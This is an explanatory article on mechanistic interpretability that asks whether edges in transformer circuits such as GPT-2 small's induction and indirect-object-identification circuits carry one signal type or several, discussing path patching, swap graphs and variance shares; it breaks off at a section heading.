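# Do the Edges in Neural Network Circuits Carry One Type of Signal or Several?

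## What an edge is and what it means for it to carry one signal or several

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs. Much of their work is about circuits, which are graphs whose nodes are components of the network and whose edges mean that one component's output affects another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual definition for language models, in which a circuit is a sparse subgraph of the network's full computational graph that is responsible for a given behaviour, and its edges represent the flow of information between components.

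An edge might carry one kind of information, such as the identity of an earlier token (a word or piece of a word). It might also carry the token's identity and position together, or identity on some texts and something else on others. The usual way of finding edges does not distinguish these cases. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced circuits in a small two-layer model by replacing the vector sent along each edge with its average over a batch of 512 sequences and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. Averaging removes everything in the vector that differed between sequences, whatever kind of information it was. This gives each edge a single importance score, so an edge that carries five kinds of information can get the same score as an edge that carries one.

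### The residual stream and attention heads

The models in question are transformers, which most circuit research describes using the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token, and every later component reads the vector and adds its output to it. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, the vector has 768 dimensions.

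Since components only add to the stream, a head in layer 9 can still use the output of a head in layer 2, unless something in between cancels it. So an edge can skip layers. The component that adds the vector is the writer, and the later component that takes its input from the stream is the reader.

Two kinds of component write to the stream, MLPs and attention heads. MLPs are small feedforward networks that work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query and takes its dot product with the key from that position and from every earlier one. These dot products are the attention scores, which a softmax function turns into weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream.

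That makes four weight matrices per head, for queries, keys, values and output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that they act only in two pairs. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, sets where the head attends. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, sets what the head copies from there. These two jobs can be cleanly separated. In a model made only of attention heads, holding the attention weights fixed at their values from a normal run makes the output a linear function of the input tokens (leaving aside a normalisation step discussed below).

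An earlier head can therefore feed into a later head's queries, keys or values, which is called Q-, K- or V-composition respectively. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves. Two heads joined by V-composition behave like a single head with its own attention pattern and OV matrix. An MLP has only one input, so the distinction doesn't apply to it.

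### The induction circuit: an edge that seems to have one type

Suppose a text has mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" comes up again. Many language models contain a pair of heads that raise the probability of "Curie" at that point, and would do the same for any other two tokens. The first, a previous-token head, attends one place back from every position and copies information about the token there, so the stream at "Curie" contains a record that "Marie" came just before. The second, an induction head, has a query at the second "Marie" that matches keys containing this record, so it attends to "Curie" and copies it.

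The edge from the previous-token head into the induction head's keys is an example of K-composition. Its natural label is "identity of the previous token", which seems sufficient.

The evidence for the mechanism is good in small models. Elhage and colleagues found it in two-layer transformers without MLPs, where the induction heads kept working on repeated sequences of random tokens, for which ordinary word statistics are no help. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, made that behaviour the definition of an induction head and studied 34 transformers during training. For large models, their evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational. For GPT-2 small, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests the query, key and value connections separately for every pair of heads in different layers. Its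 procedure selected 1,051 of 28,512 candidates. L4H11, a previous-token head in layer 4, ranked first among K-composition writers into each of the model's five induction heads.

A mistake in the original research shows that the one-word label is less secure than it looks, though. Elhage and colleagues scored each pair of heads by multiplying the relevant weight matrices and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. In their first diagram, only one first-layer head fed the induction heads. They later found that, because of a bug, their software had computed how far an induction head's query is built from the same subspace into which the previous-token head moves data. This measure responds strongly to the induction signal and filters out other kinds of composition, so it made the graph look simpler than it was. With the correct formula, the previous-token head mattered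 as much as before, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The correction revealed an extra edge rather than a second signal on the old one.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, similarly reports that the induction heads of one small model use information from a variety of paths, beyond previous-token heads and the embeddings. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads also take account of what came before the matched token. In the example above, such a head would favour an earlier "Marie" whose preceding words resemble the current context. Information about those words has to reach the head's queries and keys, and it could come along the previous-token edge or a different one.

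### What one edge adds to an attention score

The arithmetic shows where a second signal could enter. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ when a reader takes its input. It is a sum:

$$x_i = e_i + \sum_{c} o_i^{c}$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding at that position and $o_i^{c}$ is what earlier component $c$ added there. The reader's attention score from position $i$ back to position $j$ is

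$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the head, 64 in GPT-2 small. The score is linear in $x_j$, so it splits into one piece per writer. The piece that belongs to writer $w$, by way of the keys, is

$$s_{ij}^{\,w \to K} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, o_j^{w}$$

and this is what a K-composition edge contributes. The Q-composition edge has $o_i^{w}$ on the left and the whole of $x_j$ on the right. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) builds on this additivity to work out what fraction of a head's task-relevant input comes from each earlier component, with separate fractions for queries, keys and values.

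Now let the writer be a previous-token head. Its output at position $j$ is close to its OV matrix applied to the stream one place back. In GPT-2 small the embedding is itself a sum of a token vector $t$ and a position vector $p$. With $m$ for whatever earlier layers have added by that point, the edge contributes roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\; x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{w}\,\bigl(t_{j-1} + p_{j-1} + m_{j-1}\bigr)$$

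The induction explanation requires only the first term. The second would make the edge carry position as well as identity, and the third could carry almost any information. L4H11 comes after four full layers of heads and MLPs, so many components could contribute to $m$.

The second and third terms may be negligible in a given model, but this has to be measured. The result from the toy models does not automatically apply to other models, because Elhage and colleagues used a positional scheme that adds position only when the model forms queries and keys, so the residual stream had no $p$ to copy. They also noted that when the residual stream does contain positions, there is a second way to build an induction head.

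Two complications affect how such sums should be interpreted. The first is layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component reads it. The divisor depends on the entire vector, so a change on one edge slightly alters the weight of all the others. Researchers usually avoid this by holding the divisor at its observed value, as Gibson and colleagues did when they removed edges one at a time. The second is the softmax. If an edge adds the same amount to the score of every source position, the attention weights do not change, however large that amount is.

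From here on, "signal" therefore means a part of the writer's output that varies with some property of the input, where the variation changes what the reader does. That property is the signal type.

### How much an edge has room for

The architecture allows an edge to carry more than one signal. A head in GPT-2 small projects everything it copies down to 64 dimensions before writing to the 768-dimensional stream, so its OV matrix has rank at most 64 and its output can vary in up to 64 independent directions. The key matrix of the head that reads this output also has 64 rows. A K-composition edge between two heads can therefore pass up to 64 independent numbers per position, while a yes-or-no property needs only one. An MLP can write in all 768 directions.

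Counting the directions an edge uses does not give the number of signal types it carries. Token identity is one signal type, but distinguishing GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens takes many directions, and because only 64 are available, the codes for different tokens must overlap. In Gibson and colleagues' model, the "tokens" were ten abstract states, which fit into ten or fewer of the 64 dimensions. An edge that uses forty directions may therefore carry fewer signal types than an edge that uses two.

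Signals in the residual stream can be expected to overlap, because many neurons write to the same limited space. Elhage and colleagues observed that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. This argument applies to the stream as a whole. Individual heads write to small subspaces that can easily avoid overlapping, so a particular edge could carry one signal even in a crowded stream.

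In K-composition, the edge delivers exactly one number per source position for a given query, which makes it harder to tell how many signals the edge carries. Suppose the writer puts identity in one direction and position in another, perpendicular to it. If the query overlaps with both, their contributions are added together in the score and can't be separated from the score alone. To separate them, an investigator has to vary the input or decompose the writer's output vector.

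### Three meanings of "several signals"

An edge may carry different signals on different inputs. For example, it might pass on token identity in program code and the fact that the language is French in French prose, but never both at once. In that case, changing a token in the code prompts would affect the component that reads the edge, but changing the language would not. In the French prompts, the reverse would be true. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a mechanism that would produce this pattern. Each head contains many possible channels, which correspond to particular directions in its QK and OV matrices. Information passes between two tokens only when they together activate a matching set of channels, so which channel is open depends on the tokens present.

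A stronger claim is that an edge carries several signals at once, in separable directions. For two properties, this requires that both affect the reader on the same prompts. It also requires that each property have its own set of directions in the writer's output, such that erasing that set removes the property's effect and leaves the other's intact. In the idealised induction circuit of Gibson and colleagues, the stream has this layout, with the current state in one subspace and the previous state in an orthogonal one. But different writers fill the two subspaces, so each edge could still carry only one signal. An edge would carry both only if its writer filled both subspaces and its reader used both.

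Finding two kinds of variation in a vector is not enough for that. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits every stream vector into an overall mean, a part for position, a part for context and a remainder. The position part is the average over all contexts at a given position, minus the overall mean. The context part is the average over all positions for a given context, minus the same mean. Any collection of vectors laid out by position and context can be split this way, so the split alone does not guarantee that the parts lie in independent directions or show whether any reader uses them.

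The last possibility is that the edge carries several signals at once in overlapping directions, which is superposition in the strict sense. Both properties again affect the reader on the same prompts, but now reading one picks up some of the other, and every attempt to erase one disturbs the other. Overlap alone does not show that the signals interfere. If two directions in a plane are 60 degrees apart, they overlap, but a reader can pick up the first without any of the second by reading along a line perpendicular to the second. Interference is unavoidable only when there are more signals than dimensions. Otherwise it depends on the reader's weights, so an overlap between two estimated directions is only a hint of superposition.

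Some cases fit none of these neatly. When Gibson and colleagues trained their model on few enough data sources for it to memorise them, the first MLP wrote one vector for each pair of neighbouring states. That vector cannot be a sum of one part per state, because averaging such sums over a sequence would leave only counts of single states, and the model's predictions depend on counts of pairs. We can say that the edge carries a single property, the pair, or two properties fused together. Either way, the practical sign is an interaction, where the effect of changing one state depends on the other.

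### The answer depends on the unit and on the prompts

Whether an edge is single-signal also depends on what counts as one edge. Gibson and colleagues counted 15 edges in their two-layer model when each attention block was one node, and 23 once they separated queries, keys and values. The difference matters for their induction circuit. In the textbook version the second attention block takes its keys from the first attention block. In the circuit they traced, its queries, keys and values all came mainly from the first MLP, which combines the current state with the previous one. For induction to work, the queries have to supply the current state, the keys the previous state, and the values the state to be copied. Drawn as one line from MLP to attention block, that edge carries at least two signal types. Drawn as three lines, each might carry one. (The assignment follows from what induction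 requires. The ablations show only that the three connections matter.)

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) splits edges more finely by giving each token position its own copy of every head, with separate query, key and value edges between positions. If an edge carries identity at one position and something else at another, it appears to carry several signals until the positions are separated. Some researchers go further and use neurons or learned features as nodes instead of heads. Each split multiplies the number of edges, however, and a graph with one signal per edge is of little use if it is too large to read.

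The set of prompts matters just as much. A property that never varies across the prompts cannot show up as a signal, even if the edge would transmit it. Random token sequences have no grammar, so an experiment that uses them will not find an edge that carries grammar. If every prompt follows one fixed-length template with the key words in the same slots, the positions of those words never change, and an edge that carries both identity and position will appear to carry only identity. The same edge can be single-signal on this template and multi-signal on ordinary text, so a claim about an edge means little unless the unit and the prompts are specified.

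With those two things fixed, an investigator can guess what the edge carries and test the guess with counterfactual prompts, which are pairs that differ in only one property. The obvious place to try this is the circuit GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. If more than one property matters, the investigator can then divide the variation on the edge among them. Both steps can find only signals that somebody thought to name, so the next step is to decompose the weight matrices, which can reveal channels nobody had guessed. Tracing on single prompts then shows which of those channels the model uses in a given case, and heads already known to do several jobs provide indirect evidence about the edges attached to them. The investigator then intervenes on the signals to check that those that look separate are distinct and that the receiving component uses them. It is worth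 asking whether the whole circuit can be drawn with one type of signal on every edge only after these checks.

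## Testing for named signals with counterfactual prompts

Suppose an investigator suspects that an edge carries two signals, the identity of a name and its position in the sentence. The investigator can test for one of them by creating a counterfactual prompt that changes only that property. In a method called activation patching, the model then runs on the original prompt, but with the output of the edge's source component replaced by its value from the counterfactual prompt. If the model's answer changes, the source component's output carried that property in a form that later components use. With two candidate signals, it is best to create a prompt for every combination, because changing each signal alone can't show whether their effects are additive.

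*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) applied this procedure to GPT-2 small in an experiment small enough to go through number by number.

### The circuit that picks the name

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) and John is the subject (S). S1 and S2 are the first and second appearances of the subject's name, and END is the last token of the prompt. The logit difference is the model's score for the IO name minus its score for the subject's name. On 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and scored the IO name higher 99.3% of the time.

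Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. The information takes roughly this route:

- At S2, Duplicate Token heads attend back to S1. Induction heads attend to the token just after S1, using information that Previous Token heads left there. (L4H11, the previous-token head mentioned earlier, is one of these.)
- At END, four S-Inhibition heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) attend mainly to S2 and write what they find into the stream.
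- Also at END, three Name Mover heads (L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0) build their queries from that stream, attend mostly to the IO name and copy it to the output.

The other two classes are Negative Name Movers, which lower the answer's logit, and Backup Name Movers, which take over when a researcher disables the regular Name Movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

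The twelve edges of interest run from the four S-Inhibition heads to the queries of the three Name Movers, so they are Q-composition edges.

### Path patching

Activation patching changes a head's output for every component that reads it. To isolate one connection, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a new prompt, and save all the activations.
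2. Start another run on the original prompt. Freeze every attention head at its original output, except the writer, which gets its output from the new prompt.
3. Let the MLPs and layer normalisation recompute during this run.
4. Record what the reader's input becomes, for example a Name Mover's query.
5. Run the model on the original prompt once more, give the reader the recorded input, and let everything after it recompute. The change in the logit difference measures how much the edge matters.

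Freezing the other heads blocks any route that passes through a third head, but routes through MLPs stay open. An "edge" from L7H9 to L9H9 therefore includes anything the MLPs in layers 7 and 8 do with the signal.

Wang and colleagues made the new prompts by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name repeats in such a prompt, so patching from it removes every clue about which name was the duplicate. This is a good way to find edges, but it removes the token and position signals together and gives each edge one score. Finding out what kind of signal an edge carries requires more carefully chosen prompts.

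### Six combinations of position and token

The S-Inhibition heads make the Name Movers attend less to S1. They could do this by sending the subject's name ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the second name"). Either signal would give the right answer on every normal IOI prompt.

Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads from prompts in which one clue was right and the other was missing or wrong. In the source prompt, the repeated name could be in the same slot as in the original or in the other slot, and it could be the original subject's name, a random name or the original IO's name. The table shows these six combinations for the Mary and John prompt, with Alice and Bob as the random names. The logit difference is always Mary's score minus John's. The last column comes from the formula below.

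| Names in the source prompt | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference | Additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | original | random | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John and Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John and Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | inverted | random | −1.96 | −2.31 |
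| Mary and John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Inverting the token signal alone halves the logit difference, but Mary, the correct answer, still has the higher logit. Inverting the position signal alone gives John the higher logit. Inverting both gives John almost as large a lead as Mary originally had, because the Name Movers now attend to S1 and copy it.

Wang and colleagues summarised the results with a simple formula:

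$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{pos} + 0.99\, S_{tok}$$

Here $S_{pos}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{tok}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or inverted token signal. The mean error is 7% of the unpatched logit difference. By this measure, the position signal matters more than twice as much as the token signal.

The raw numbers support the claim that the effects add. Inverting position lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the token signal is original, 4.41 when it is random and 4.93 when it is inverted. If the effect of position depended heavily on the token, these three numbers would be much further apart. (How to turn the six values into variance shares is a matter for the next section.)

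Much of the remaining error arises because the formula has no constant term. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of 0.28 would reduce the mean error to about 0.10, or 3% of the baseline. The constant would represent a small leftover preference for Mary, which is not surprising because the rest of the model still runs on the original prompt.

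However, an additive fit doesn't show that the two signals lie in separate directions, because contributions from overlapping directions can also add.

It also doesn't show that both signals matter on the same prompt, because each value is an average over many prompts. Suppose position alone decided the answer on 70% of prompts and the token alone decided it on the other 30%, each time with a logit difference of 3.30 in the direction that signal indicated. The averages would follow the same formula, since 70% of 3.30 is 2.31 and 30% is 0.99. Results from single prompts would distinguish the two cases. With the original position and an inverted token, this mixture would give values near 3.3 and −3.3, while two signals acting together would give values around 1.3 to 1.8.

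### What the position signal might be

"Position" could mean the absolute position of S1 (for example, the seventh token), its distance from S2, or whether S1 was the first or second name.

To test the first possibility, Wang and colleagues patched the S-Inhibition heads from prompts with longer openings, which shifted all the names later but kept the distance between S1 and S2 the same. The logit difference was 3.56 before patching and 3.57 after. Absolute position seems not to matter, and they expected most of the signal to encode S1's position relative to S2. But the longer opening also keeps the names in the same order, so this test doesn't distinguish distance from order. Adding words between the two clauses would change the distance while keeping the order.

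The apparent position signal could also be partly a token signal about the neighbouring word. In all 15 templates, "and" follows the first name and some other word follows the second. Induction heads normally copy the token that came after the earlier match, so here they could pass on "and" or "went", and either would indicate which name was repeated. Prompts with the same word or punctuation mark after both names would test this. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the induction heads come to provide positional information, and they listed this as a gap in their account.

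But they did trace the signal back one step. The Duplicate Token and induction heads feed mainly into the S-Inhibition heads' values. When they patched in these earlier heads' outputs from prompts with an altered position signal, the logit difference dropped at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads themselves. When the prompts instead had a different subject name in the same position, it dropped less than 8% as much.

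The same method finds different signals in neighbouring parts of the circuit. The earlier heads together send almost only a position signal, while the S-Inhibition heads send both position and token signals. The token signal presumably comes more directly from the residual stream at S2, which the S-Inhibition heads attend to and which already contains the embedding of "John".

### From a group of heads to a single edge

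The six-way experiment patched the entire output of four heads at once, and that output goes to every later component. It therefore shows that two signals leave the group, but not that any one of the twelve edges from an S-Inhibition head to a Name Mover carries both.

Every edge could still carry only one signal, in either of two ways. Different heads might send different signals, with L7H9 sending only position, for example, and L8H10 only the token. Or one head might write both signals, with one Name Mover responding only to position and another only to the token. Either arrangement could produce the table above when the effects are averaged over the group.

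Wang and colleagues patched the whole group because the later Negative and Backup Name Movers depend on earlier heads of their own classes, and path patching ignores interactions within a class. They wanted to measure each signal's total effect on the answer, which is different from measuring what one edge carries.

To test one edge, an investigator would use path patching to substitute the output of a single S-Inhibition head from each of the six source prompts, and record how the query of a single Name Mover changes. Measuring the effect at the Name Mover would be better than measuring it at the model's output, because the circuit compensates for damage. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. A change on one edge might therefore barely affect the final answer even if the Name Mover responds strongly.

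A suitable local measure is the change in the Name Mover's preference for IO over S1, before the softmax:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,(q_{\text{patched}} - q_{\text{original}})^{\top}(k_{IO} - k_{S1})$$

Here $q$ is the Name Mover's query at END, $k_{IO}$ and $k_{S1}$ are its keys at the two names, and $d$ is 64. Subtracting one key from the other cancels anything the edge adds equally to both scores. The patch doesn't change the keys, because it is at END and later positions cannot affect earlier ones.

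If only the position signal changes $\Delta$, the edge carries only that signal on these prompts. If both signals change $\Delta$ on the same prompts, the edge carries both. The investigator would also have to decide whether to freeze the MLPs between the writer and the reader. If they aren't frozen, a signal might reach the reader only after an MLP has transformed it.

The test would have to treat keys and values separately for the edges into the S-Inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues found that the Duplicate Token heads L0H1 and L3H0 influence both, with opposite effects on the logit difference.

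### Position and token as variables in a causal model

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) examined how the four heads divide the two signals. They repeated the experiment on a larger set of prompts and turned the result into a causal model, a small program whose variables stand for hypothesised steps in the network's computation. The program computes two variables from the prompt, the subject's position and the subject's token. It then checks whether each variable matches the prompt, inverts its contribution if it does not, and predicts the logit difference as a linear function of the two.

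The check matters when an experimenter intervenes. Suppose the experimenter sets the program's position variable to its value on a prompt with the names in the other order. The program then predicts a specific, lower logit difference. The experimenter makes the corresponding change in GPT-2 small by replacing part of the heads' outputs with its value on the other prompt. If that part carries only position, the model's logit difference should match the program's prediction.

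Mueller and colleagues first tried assigning whole heads to variables. The best assignment matched L7H3, L7H9 and L8H6 to the position variable and L8H10 to the token variable. These heads seem to carry separate variables, so every edge could have one type.

But swapping values along directions within the heads' outputs matched the predicted effects more closely than swapping whole heads. Distributed alignment search, which learns directions that produce those effects, reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the token. The larger improvement for the token suggests that L8H10 is not the only head that carries it, or that L8H10 also carries something else.

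Some improvement is unsurprising, since learning directions allows far more freedom than choosing among four heads. Learned directions can also produce the predicted effect even if the model doesn't normally use them, a problem known as the subspace patching illusion.

Even the lowest errors are large. A mean squared error of 2.1 or 2.2 means predictions are typically off by about 1.5, on a quantity that averaged about 3.5 in the original experiment. Some of this error probably reflects ordinary differences between prompts, which a program with two variables can't predict. Mueller and colleagues concluded that position and token can be disentangled. That seems fair as a description of the general pattern, but the errors are large enough that other signals could also be present.

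### Input swap graphs

So far, the investigator has had to think of the candidate signals in advance. An input swap graph reduces this need by testing every possible swap within a set of prompts.

The investigator picks a component and about a hundred prompts. For each ordered pair of prompts, the investigator runs the model on the first but replaces the component's output with its output on the second, and measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes. The results form a graph in which each prompt is a node and a strong link means that swapping the two prompts made little difference. Prompts that are interchangeable for that component form clusters, and the investigator looks for what the prompts in each cluster have in common. The six-way experiment is a special case in which the investigator chooses the swaps by hand.

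For L8H6 in GPT-2 small, the graph splits into two clusters that match the order of the names. When all the prompts have the same order, they separate mainly by the subject's name. So L8H6 seems to write both position and the subject's name, with position the stronger signal. MIB assigned L8H6 to position as the best single label for the head, which is compatible with the head also writing a second signal.

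The method can also reveal unexpected signals. The graph for L9H7, a weak Backup Name Mover in the same model, groups the prompts by the subject's gender, which the task does not require. In the six-way experiment, replacing "John" with "Mary" changes gender as well as name, so if the S-Inhibition heads sent any gender information, the experiment would have counted it as part of the token signal. Using only names of one gender would remove this ambiguity.

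Swap graphs can group two prompts together by coincidence. If a component stored a number but the output depended only on whether that number was odd or even, 3 and 7 would fall in the same cluster. Measuring the full output distribution makes such coincidences less likely than measuring only the logit difference. The number of runs also grows with the square of the number of prompts. In the larger models GPT-Neo-2.7B and Pythia-2.8B, many components form clusters that match none of the obvious candidates well.

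A standard swap graph also describes a component rather than an edge. Swapping a reader's queries instead of a writer's output comes closer to testing an edge. For example, the graph for the queries of the Name Mover L9H9 splits by name order. But those queries combine contributions from many writers, so a graph for a single edge would again require path patching.

### When both names are repeated

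All these results come from prompts in which only the subject's name appears twice. Wang and colleagues also tried repeating both names by adding a sentence about the IO, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the clause in which John gives something away. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time. Adding a sentence about John instead had no such effect (3.64, with 0.4% wrong), so the longer prompt alone does not explain the drop.

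In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on prompts like these. They compared GPT-2 small with the original circuit on normal prompts and on prompts where the IO name appears twice (DoubleIO) or three times (TripleIO). They then extended the circuit for each new kind of prompt. The table gives the logit differences.

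| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does better than the full model on the new prompts, which is a warning sign, because a circuit is supposed to explain what the model does. Nainani and colleagues traced the problem to the way researchers test circuits, which is to replace everything outside the circuit with averages. In the original circuit, S2 is the only token with a route to END through the Duplicate Token and induction heads. The test therefore blocks the routes from the repeated "Mary", which are open in the full model, and in effect shows the circuit which name to avoid.

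The extended circuits use the same 26 heads and keep all 110 original edges. The DoubleIO circuit adds 10 edges and the TripleIO circuit adds 20, all on routes from the extra copies of the IO name. An edge list built from one template can therefore be incomplete even when it includes all the right heads.

The edge labels also change on DoubleIO prompts. L8H6 divides its attention about equally between S2 and the second "Mary", while L7H3 and L7H9 still attend mostly to S2. The edges from L8H6 to the Name Movers so probably carry information about both names, one part helping the right answer and the other working against it. The label "position of a repeated name" fits both sets of prompts better than "position of the subject", which was adequate for the original template. Repeating the six-way experiment on DoubleIO prompts would require varying the signals about each repeated name separately.

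Nainani and colleagues also found that both the model and the extended circuit did better on DoubleIO prompts when the IO name came first. They linked this to L2H2, a Previous Token head that attends strongly to whichever name came first in the prompt and much less to the other. Averaging over both orders would hide this difference.

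## Dividing the variance on an edge among signal types

In GPT-2 small, changing either the position or the identity of the repeated name changes the logit difference, so the S-Inhibition heads must send at least two signals. Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, estimates the percentage of the variation that each signal accounts for, with the percentages adding up to 100. A signal with a small percentage can still have a large effect on the model, so a large percentage for one signal is not enough to call an edge single-signal.

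### Main effects, interaction and residual

Suppose an investigator varies two properties of the prompts, called factors, and each factor has several possible values, called levels. In the IOI prompts, the factors might be the order of the names and the subject's name. The design is balanced if every combination of levels has the same number of prompts.

For each prompt, the investigator records a vector, such as one head's output at the last token. Let $y_{abr}$ be the vector for level $a$ of the first factor, level $b$ of the second, and prompt $r$ within that combination. It splits into five parts:

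$$y_{abr} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_b + \gamma_{ab} + \varepsilon_{abr}$$

- $\mu$ is the grand mean, the average of all the vectors.
- $\alpha_a$ is the main effect of the first factor: the average of all vectors at level $a$, minus $\mu$. The main effect of the second factor, $\beta_b$, works the same way.
- $\gamma_{ab}$ is the interaction: the average for that combination of levels, minus $\mu$, $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_b$. It is zero if the two effects simply add.
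- $\varepsilon_{abr}$ is the residual, the difference between this prompt's vector and the average for its combination.

The total variance is the average squared distance of the vectors from the grand mean. With angle brackets for an average over all prompts, a balanced design gives

$$\langle \|y-\mu\|^2 \rangle = \langle \|\alpha\|^2 \rangle + \langle \|\beta\|^2 \rangle + \langle \|\gamma\|^2 \rangle + \langle \|\varepsilon\|^2 \rangle$$

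Each variance share is one term on the right divided by the total, so the first factor's share is $\langle \|\alpha\|^2 \rangle / \langle \|y-\mu\|^2 \rangle$. This is the same as doing an ordinary analysis of variance on each coordinate of the vector and adding up the results.

The terms add up without cross products because each factor's effects average to zero and every level of one factor is paired with every level of the other equally often. The vectors $\alpha_a$ and $\beta_b$ do not have to be perpendicular. For example, if the investigator records a single number instead of a vector, both effects lie on the same line, and the shares still add up to 100%. So one cannot tell from the shares whether two signals have separate directions or are in superposition.

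A large interaction may also mean either that the edge combines two properties or that it carries one property the investigator hasn't named. Suppose an edge signals only whether two names match, and the investigator chooses the first name and the second name as the factors. Every first name gives the same result on average, and so does every second name, so neither factor has a main effect and the interaction accounts for 100% of the variance. If the investigator had used "same or different" as a single factor, all of that variance would be a main effect.

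A simpler method is to vary one factor at a time. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, using a two-layer recurrent transformer they had trained to do arithmetic modulo 23. They took an equation with three variables, changed one variable's name across 128 prompts, and divided the variance of each head's output by the output's average squared length. Of the 16 heads in the first layer, heads 4 and 8 responded mainly to the first variable, heads 5 and 12 to the second, and heads 3, 7, 11 and 14 to the third. This was enough to sort the heads into groups, but varying one factor at a time cannot reveal interactions between factors, and the ratios for different factors do not add up to a total.

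### Measuring the shares on one edge

To apply the full method to the edge from the S-Inhibition head L8H6 to the queries of the Name Mover L9H9, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the factors and their levels, for example two name orders and ten subject names.
2. Write five base sentences and make a version of each for all 20 combinations, which gives 100 prompts. Make sure that the other name in the sentence is unrelated to either factor.
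3. Run GPT-2 small on every prompt and record L8H6's output at the last token.
4. Calculate the shares for this output, which is what the writer adds to the stream.
5. Multiply each output by L9H9's query weights, holding the layer normalisation divisor fixed, and calculate the shares again for what the reader receives.
6. Check the effects on sentences that played no part in estimating them.

The last step is necessary because the factors always get some share of the variance by chance. If L8H6's output had nothing to do with name order or the subject's name, they would still appear to explain about 19% of the variance (19 divided by 99). The main effect of the subject's name would get about 9%, which could easily be mistaken for a weak signal.

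Held-out sentences correct for this. The investigator estimates $\mu$ and $\beta_b$ from the first set of sentences and measures how much adding $\beta_b$ improves the prediction on the second set:

$$\text{held-out share of the name} = 1 - \frac{\langle \|y - \mu - \beta_b\|^2 \rangle}{\langle \|y - \mu\|^2 \rangle}$$

This is around zero or slightly negative for pure noise. The new sentences should use the same ten names, because the first set gives estimates only for those names.

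### The shares for the name-picking circuit

Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads together and published the average logit difference for each of six combinations of position and token signal. They did not publish variance shares, so the shares below are new calculations from those six averages.

The grand mean is 0.277. The average is 2.590 with the original position signal and −2.037 with the inverted one, so the main effect of position is ±2.313. For the token signal, the averages are 1.280 (original), 0.245 (random) and −0.695 (inverted), which gives main effects of 1.003, −0.032 and −0.972. The interaction is what remains of each of the six values after subtracting the grand mean and both main effects, and it is at most 0.152 in magnitude.

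| Source of variation | Sum of squares | Variance share | Average drop when inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position signal | 32.11 | 89.0% | 4.63 |
| Token signal | 3.90 | 10.8% | 1.98 |
| Interaction | 0.07 | 0.2% | not applicable |

The interaction is very small, which confirms that the two effects are nearly additive. The shares, like the six values, describe the four heads as a group rather than any one edge.

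The calculation uses only averages, so it also has no residual and leaves out variation between prompts, which could be large. In the earlier example, a model gives the same averages but uses only position on 70% of prompts and only the token on the rest. On single prompts, with each signal either original or inverted, position would account for 49% of the variance and the token for 9%. The remaining 42% would arise because the model uses different signals on different prompts. If it used both signals together on every prompt, there would be little variation of this kind. Running every base sentence in every combination, and treating the sentence as a third factor, would distinguish the two cases.

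### Why a signal with 10.8% of the variance still matters

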